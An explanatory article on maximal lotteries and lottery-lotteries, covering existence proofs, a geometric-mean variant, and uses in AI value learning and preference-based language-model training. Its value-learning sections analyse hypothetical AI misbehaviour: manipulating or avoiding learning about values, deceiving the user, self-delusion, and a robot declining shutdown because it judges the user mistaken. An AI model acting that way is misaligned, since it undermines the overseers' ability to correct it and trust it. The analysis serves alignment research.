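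The argument also assumed that the limit inherits the sequence's resistance to spread-out challengers, but the commenter then found a counterexample. Of its three voters, one values only x, one values y at 1 and x at 2/3, and one values z at 1 and x at 2/3. The sequence gives probability 1/3 to each of three lotteries: x for certain, a y–z lottery whose chance of y falls toward 2/3, and a y–z lottery whose chance of z falls toward 2/3.

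When the challenger is x for certain, each y–z lottery before the limit narrowly wins one voter, so the challenger wins 4/9 of comparisons and loses 2/9. In the limit those narrow wins become ties, and the challenger's margin jumps from 2/9 to 4/9. A spread-out challenger close to x can't reach that margin over the sequence, because it loses the voter who values only x whenever it faces x for certain. Its margin is at most 3/9 in the long run. Resistance to spread-out challengers therefore doesn't establish enough about the limit, and the commenter retracted the proof. The example didn't show that the algorithm ever produces such a sequence, so a cleverer analysis still seemed possible at the time.

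Another commenter proved that lottery-lotteries as close to maximal as we like exist if a "Stably-Good-Response Conjecture" is true. The conjecture says that for every opponent and every tolerance ε, there is a response that loses by less than ε to that opponent and to all sufficiently similar ones. Copying the opponent guarantees a tie, but the copy may lose badly if the opponent then changes slightly.

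The proof uses compactness to reduce the problem to a finite game. If the Stably-Good-Response Conjecture holds, finitely many responses are enough to handle every possible opponent. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then gives a mixture of those responses that loses to no opponent by more than about ε. The proof is valid, but the 25-voter electorate has no such mixture when ε is below 1/3400, so the conjecture is false as well.

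### Settling for a weaker requirement

One way to guarantee existence is to count ties in favor of a lottery-lottery M, so that M qualifies if no challenger has more than a 1/2 chance of being strictly preferred to it. The commenter who proposed this replaced the single payoff at each jump with the whole interval of nearby values, then used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which allows set-valued payoffs. Limits of Garrabrant's grid solutions also qualify. A voter who strictly prefers one lottery to another still does after small changes to both, so a challenger with more than a 1/2 chance against the limit would also have beaten the solutions on fine grids.

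A commenter objected that this requirement is too weak. If every voter has the same favorite, M needs to elect that favorite only half the time and can do anything otherwise. A challenger that always offers the favorite is then strictly preferred only in the other half of cases, which is allowed. The commenter suggested lowering the permitted 1/2 as far as possible for each electorate. With a unanimous favorite it can go down to 0, which forces M to elect the favorite every time. Nobody in the discussion worked out which of the rule's other properties would still hold after this change.

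Another proposal changes the electorate instead of the definition. It replaces each voter with many voters whose utilities differ slightly, so that the electorate has a continuous density and exact indifference between two different lotteries has probability zero. The commenter argued that payoffs then become continuous and an equilibrium exists. But payoffs still jump where the two lotteries coincide, because a majority that prefers to move probability from y to x prefers even the smallest such move by the same margin.

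The conclusion is still correct. Let M be a limit of the grid solutions. A challenger B to which M gives zero probability can't beat M, because the remaining jump then has no weight. If M gives B positive probability, then for any two small shifts away from B in opposite directions, voters as a whole like at least one no less than B. The shifted challenger does at least as well against M as B does, and it can't beat M, so B can't either. Opposite shifts are unavailable only if B is a single candidate. In that case, if voters as a whole like some shift no less than B, the same argument applies. Otherwise, a majority prefers B to each shift, so B is a lottery Condorcet winner and electing B for certain is maximal.

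This result applies when the electorate represents continuous uncertainty about one person's values, but it doesn't apply directly to real elections, which have finitely many voters.

For real elections, the commenter suggested shrinking the clouds toward the original voters and using the limit of each candidate's final chance of being elected. This gives an answer even for the 25 voters, though not one that comes from a maximal lottery-lottery. It also elects any lottery Condorcet winner who would remain one after small changes in the voters' utilities. However, there may be several limits, depending on how the clouds shrink. The commenter proposed taking the center of the set of all limits to preserve lottery independence, but only sketched why that would work.

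### Replacing majority votes with geometric means

In May 2024, a LessWrong user called Lorxus avoided the existence problem by dropping majority comparisons. *Geometrically Maximal Lottery Lotteries Exist* and its sequel score each lottery-lottery by the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. For n voters, this is the nth root of the product

v₁(L) × v₂(L) × … × vₙ(L),

where vᵢ(L) is voter i's expected utility from the final draw. A maximal lottery-lottery in this sense is one with the highest score. It always exists, because the score changes continuously with L and a continuous function on a compact space has a maximum. There can be no cycles either, since every option gets a single number.

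The score depends only on the candidates' final chances, so randomizing over lotteries cannot raise it. In the anarchy example with ε below 1/3, the even split among the three leaders already has the highest score. Many lottery-lotteries lead to the same final chances, which is one reason the solutions are generally not unique, as Lorxus found. But if some outcome gives every voter utility above 0, each voter's expected utility is the same in every solution.

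Garrabrant regards this as a different rule because it amounts to Nash bargaining, which isn't majoritarian. John Nash's bargaining solution picks the agreement with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Lorxus's rule makes the same choice if each party's utility without a deal is 0. Lorxus drew on a series of posts about geometric averages that Garrabrant wrote in November and December 2022, after his posts on voting.

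If 51 voters value c at 1 and d at 0 and the other 49 have the opposite values, the geometric rule gives c a 51% chance, as random dictatorship does, instead of electing c for certain. In the earlier example with a compromise that everyone values at 0.95, the rule elects the compromise rather than the majority's favorite. Lorxus compares the result to a settlement two armies might reach if they could negotiate instead of fighting.

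The geometric rule satisfies participation in the expected-utility sense, which ordinary maximal lotteries do not. The old result has the highest score among the existing voters. If a newcomer's vote changes the result, the new result scores no higher among those voters, so the newcomer must value it at least as much as the old one. Lorxus also proposes a criterion called modularity, which requires that when two groups of voters merge, the merged result scores at least as high as letting either group decide alone, or choosing which group decides at random with probability proportional to its size. The rule meets this criterion because it maximizes the same score.

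However, the geometric rule requires ballots to specify what counts as 0 for each voter, because adding a constant to all of a voter's utilities can change the result, unlike under Garrabrant's rule. A single voter who values an outcome at 0 can prevent it from being chosen with probability 1 whenever some other outcome gives everyone more than 0.

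## Using maximal lotteries when an AI is unsure what people value

Value learning means designing an AI system to infer what people value and act on it, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The LessWrong overview page *Value Learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who suggested in 2011 that a system should assign a probability to each utility function in a pool of possible ones and choose the action with the highest expected value across the pool.

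The forum post *Maximal lotteries for value learning* keeps the pool but replaces the averaging with a vote. The voters are the utility functions one person might have, each with a vote share equal to its probability. The candidates are the AI's policies, or possible plans of action.

### Possible values as voters

In the post's example, Ann asks a robot to buy her favorite fruit. The robot knows she likes only one of apples, bananas and oranges. It assigns each a probability of 1/3 and can't ask her which one she likes. For the same money, it can buy ten of one fruit or a basket with one of each.

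| Purchase | If Ann likes apples | If Ann likes bananas | If Ann likes oranges | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| 10 bananas | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10/3 |
| 10 oranges | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10/3 |
| Basket | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The basket is better than each of the other purchases (ten apples, ten bananas or ten oranges) in two cases out of three. It is therefore the Condorcet winner, and the robot buys it, even though each of the others has more than three times the basket's expected utility.

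Voting uses only the order in which each utility function ranks the outcomes, so the rival functions need no common scale. Suppose the designers rescale the apple hypothesis so that each apple counts as 100 instead of 1. Expected utility now favors apples, although Ann's preferences under that hypothesis haven't changed. The designers can't tell from Ann's behavior which scale is right, because multiplying a utility function by a positive constant changes none of the choices it leads to.

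The drawback is that the rule ignores how much is at stake. The fruit example has the same structure as the anarchy election, with the basket in place of anarchy and ε = 0.1. Maximal lottery-lotteries would pick one of the three fruits at random, which would give Ann an expected 10/3 pieces of her favorite under every hypothesis.

Unequal probabilities can make the result dangerous. Suppose the robot gives 51% probability to Ann slightly preferring plan A to plan B, and 49% to A being a disaster by her standards. The maximal lottery chooses A with certainty, and so would a maximal lottery-lottery if these were the only two plans. The hypotheses about Ann aren't parties to a conflict, and only one of them is true, so we can't defend this choice as we might in an election, by saying that the majority would have won a fight.

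### Free information and the "cake or death" problem

The post proves that a robot following this rule never does worse by learning about Ann's values, as long as the learning itself doesn't lower her utility. Suppose Ann has a switch that she turns on with probability qᵢ if her utility function is uᵢ, and that looking at the switch doesn't itself lower utility under any uᵢ. Let A be a maximal policy for a robot that knows the switch is on, and B a maximal policy for one that knows it is off. Then, for a robot that doesn't yet know, it is maximal to look at the switch and follow A if it is on and B if it is off.

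We can prove this by comparing that policy with any rival policy C. If the switch is on, A is maximal for the updated probabilities, so it does at least as well as whatever C does in that case. If the switch is off, the same holds for B. The policy's overall margin over C is an average of these two nonnegative margins, so it is nonnegative too. The proof that maximal lotteries are consistent works the same way, with two electorates in place of the two switch positions.

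It matters that asking is free. Suppose the robot is 60% sure that Ann likes apples, and that asking her takes so long that it can then buy only nine pieces of fruit. There is a 60% chance that buying ten apples right away gives a better result than asking, so the robot doesn't ask. Ann then has a 40% chance of getting nothing she likes, even though asking would have guaranteed her nine pieces of fruit she likes. However small the loss from asking, the robot won't ask if one hypothesis is more than 50% likely and it can already do the best thing under that hypothesis.

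The post applies its theorem to a problem from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). An AI that learns its values while it works already has some values, which can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns. In Armstrong's example, an AI considers it equally likely that cakes or deaths are good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right.

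In the naive version, the AI judges its future actions by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it expects an even chance of baking one cake, which it values at 0.5, or causing three deaths, which it values at 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, worth 1.5, so it prefers not to ask. This is a mistake because the cake is worth 1, not 0.5, if the AI learns that cake is good. Similarly, the three deaths are worth 3 if it learns that death is good, so asking is worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

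The AI also asks first under the maximal lottery rule. If cake is good, asking first beats causing three deaths, and if death is good, the two policies tie.

Armstrong also gives a more sophisticated version, in which the AI can make three of one thing (the easy one) but only one of the other (the hard one), and will find out which is easy before it acts. Without further information, it makes three of the easy thing, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the hard thing is the good one, it makes one of those, for a utility of 1. An AI that expects this news therefore avoids it.

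*Maximal lotteries for value learning* describes a version in which the AI tries to produce either one cake or one death, and the hard task succeeds only 10% of the time. Suppose the good task is the hard one. An AI that learns this and then finds out which task is hard will attempt that task. 10% of the time it beats an AI that does the easy task, and otherwise the two tie, so it has no reason to avoid learning that the good task is hard.

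The AI has no motive to stay ignorant because it treats Ann's values as a fixed fact to be discovered, not because it uses maximal lotteries. An AI that maximizes expected utility under the same assumptions also never loses by looking at the switch. Armstrong's own solution is to require that no action by the AI can change the probability it expects to give to any utility function, even once other facts are taken as known. The post's theorem similarly assumes that the probabilities qᵢ don't depend on what the robot does.

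### What happens when the values are known

Under maximal lotteries, a robot that has learned Ann's utility function with certainty maximizes its chance of doing at least as well as a rival, rather than her expected utility. Suppose Ann's utility equals her wealth, and the robot can get her either $10 for sure or a 10% chance of $1,000. The robot takes the sure $10 because it is better 90% of the time, even though the gamble is worth $100 on average.

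This isn't simply caution. The robot also prefers a 60% chance of $101 to a sure $100, because the gamble comes out ahead 60% of the time. In general, let one option pay a larger sum with probability x and the other a smaller sum with probability y, independently. The first option does better whenever it pays, which has probability x. The second does better only when it pays and the first doesn't, which has probability y(1 − x). The robot therefore prefers the first option when

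x > y(1 − x), which is the same as x > y/(1 + y).

The threshold does not depend on the sums of money. For y = 1 it is 1/2, which explains both examples. For y = 0.1 it is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the robot would choose a 10% chance of $100 over a 9% chance of $1 million.

There can even be cycles when the robot knows exactly what Ann wants. Suppose it can choose between

- $2 for sure
- a 51% chance of $3, and otherwise $1
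- a 40% chance of $4, and otherwise $1.50.

The second option beats the first 51% of the time, the first beats the third 60% of the time, and the third beats the second about 69% of the time. The maximal lottery gives the first option a probability of about 64%, the second about 33%, and the third about 3%. The third option pays the most on average, $2.50, but gets the smallest probability.

Repetition reduces the problem, but not for a high-stakes decision made only once. If the choice between $10 and a 10% chance of $1,000 comes up seven times in one episode, always gambling has a 52% chance of beating always taking the $10, because a single win is enough. *Maximal lotteries for value learning* notes that with many repetitions the winning policy approaches maximizing expected utility.

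Comparing policies by expected utility, as lottery-lotteries do, would remove the anomaly. When the robot knows Ann's utility function, there is only one voter, who values the gamble at $100 and the sure payment at $10, so the gamble wins every comparison. A maximal distribution over policies also always exists when the list of policies is finite.

According to the post, this change requires choosing whose beliefs determine the expected utilities. Using the robot's beliefs would give it a motive to delude itself into thinking its plan is good, and using Ann's would give the robot a motive to deceive her. Garrabrant's voting rule doesn't require this choice, because each lottery's definition includes its odds.

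The robot has a motive to delude itself only if it scores its plans by what it will believe afterward. If it uses the beliefs it has before acting, it gains nothing from self-delusion, because it correctly predicts that the plan will go badly. Similarly, using only the beliefs Ann has at the start would remove the robot's motive to deceive her later, but the robot would then act on any mistakes she had already made.

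### Reading actions as evidence

The post fixes Ann's utility function at the start of each episode, so the robot gains nothing by changing her values through manipulation or brain surgery, unless she wants them changed. But the robot also ignores natural changes in her values, so the post suggests episodes of no more than a few days to keep these changes small.

The robot won't always let Ann turn it off. It may take her attempt as evidence that its actions are bad by her standards, and comply. But it may conclude that she is mistaken, for instance because she thinks it stole a purse that has fallen under the couch. It would then help her find the purse first, which is risky unless the robot is right about the purse.

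The post compares its proposal with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In that method, the human knows the utility function and the AI doesn't, and both are rewarded for how well the AI maximizes it. This also gives the AI a reason to learn, but it assumes that the human plays the best possible strategy and sees through any manipulation. The maximal lottery approach doesn't need this assumption, but the AI must give the correct utility function a positive probability from the start, and its other starting beliefs must be reasonable. For example, a robot that is nearly certain that Ann hates talking or being watched would struggle to learn anything about her.

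A commenter objected that the proposal assumes someone has already solved the hard part, which is specifying how the AI should interpret people's actions as evidence about their values. In the theorem, the robot knows how likely each possible Ann is to turn on the switch, but in reality every small action is some sort of evidence about what she values. The commenter argued that the AI can't be left to work out the interpretation for itself, because learning how actions relate to values doesn't make that knowledge part of its goal. If the goal has a gap, training will probably fill it with something that scores perfectly during training but isn't what the designers wanted.

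*Learning and manipulating learning*, a post about a 2020 conference paper, supports the objection. It warns that an AI can manipulate even a process that updates prior probabilities on evidence, and that designers have to specify how facts about the world bear on facts about preferences. The objection applies equally to Dewey's proposal, so it isn't a reason to prefer averaging to voting. The commenter thought maximal lotteries might still help to "soften the edges" of a method that already interprets people roughly correctly.

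### Training language models on many people's preferences

When an AI serves many people, the voters are real people, and developers can ask them which of two answers they prefer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

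Training a standard reward model already amounts to using a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed that, with enough data, such a model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the number of one-on-one comparisons an answer wins, added up over all voters and all rival answers. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) builds on this theorem.

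Suppose two people rank red>green>blue and three rank blue>red>green. Red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model scores red highest, even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by 3 to 2.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has no such scores. It looks for a model whose answers hold up against those of any rival model when people compare the two. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery over all possible answers up to some maximum length, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. The share of people who choose a over b is then

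P(a preferred to b) + ½ P(indifferent) = ½ + ½ M(a, b),

where M(a, b) is the margin of a over b. Halving every payoff in a game and adding a constant doesn't change the best strategies, so this is the same game that proves maximal lotteries exist.

The researchers tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by asking it for its favorite color. For each simulated population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by repeatedly drawing two colors and one person at random and recording which color that person preferred. They trained one copy of Gemma as a reward model and a second to maximize the scores it received from the first.

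A third copy learned by self-play. It produced several answers at a time, and each answer's reward was the average share of people who preferred it to the others. If the model answers "red" too often, the color that beats red gets a higher reward, which moves the model back toward a balanced mix.

| Simulated population | Trained on reward-model scores | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red>green>blue, three rank blue>red>green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
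| The same five people, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people in a symmetric cycle | One arbitrary color (green in this run) | Each color about 33% of the time |

The results match the theory, but they come from a choice among three color words and don't show that self-play makes a better assistant. The setup also helped the self-play model. Self-play training used the percentages in the data directly instead of estimating them with another model, and the researchers made 10% of each training batch an even sample of the three colors. In both methods, they set the usual penalty for moving away from the original model to zero. With that penalty, reward-model training would end up somewhere between the original model's answers and the top-scoring answer.

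Red may be a better compromise than blue for the first population, because nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last.

Adding an option can still change the result under maximal lotteries. In the second row, green makes no difference because blue beats it too, but an option that created a cycle would. The independence property that Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite concerns how society compares two lotteries over the existing options, not each option's final probability of winning.

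Real answers are long texts, and one summary of the French Revolution is unlikely to beat every other possible summary in a majority vote. The researchers therefore rely on the Smith set, the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. A maximal lottery picks only from this set, but the set could be very large and include answers that differ a lot in quality.

The paper also compares a language model before such training to random dictatorship. A model that imitates its training text in effect picks one of the text's writers at random, with chances proportional to how much each wrote. Maximal lottery training replaces these proportional chances with majority rule.

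In *EGGROLL-IPO*, a 2026 follow-up, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues combine maximal lotteries with a way for many people to train a model together. They object that AI companies align their models to documents the companies write rather than to users' preferences. Standard training makes this hard to change, because the computers involved must exchange large amounts of data. An alternative called evolution strategies needs only one number from each computer, so participants could contribute their preferences and computing power to one shared model.

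Adding up these preferences would again produce the Borda count. Lamerton and colleagues instead use a training objective that leads to the maximal lottery. This objective did better than a simple win-or-lose score in three controlled experiments on cycles, added options and sequences of words.

### Weak majorities and large minorities

Social choice researchers use a rule's distortion to measure how much utility can be lost by ignoring strength of preference. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any option could give to the average utility the rule achieves. For maximal lotteries, distortion has no upper limit if the rule uses only true rankings. In the anarchy election, where the rule picks anarchy over any leader, the ratio is 1/(3ε), or about 333 when ε = 0.001.

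Real comparison data may be less extreme, because people who barely prefer one answer don't always choose it. Suppose 51% of people slightly prefer answer A and choose it 55% of the time, while the other 49% strongly prefer B and always choose it. B wins 0.51 × 0.45 + 0.49, or about 72%, of the comparisons, so Nash learning trains the model to give B. Inconsistent choices thus make the result depend partly on how strongly people prefer an answer, which the rule otherwise ignores. With only two answers, a reward model would also favor B, so this advantage isn't unique to maximal lotteries.

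The effect disappears when both sides have firm preferences. If 51% always choose A and 49% always choose B, Nash learning produces a model that gives everyone A. But a language model can give different people different answers. If the prompt includes information about the user or the situation, the vote can be limited to people for whom that context is relevant, and a group that is a minority overall may be a majority among them. Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that preferences depend on context in this way, but they leave estimating these preferences to future work.
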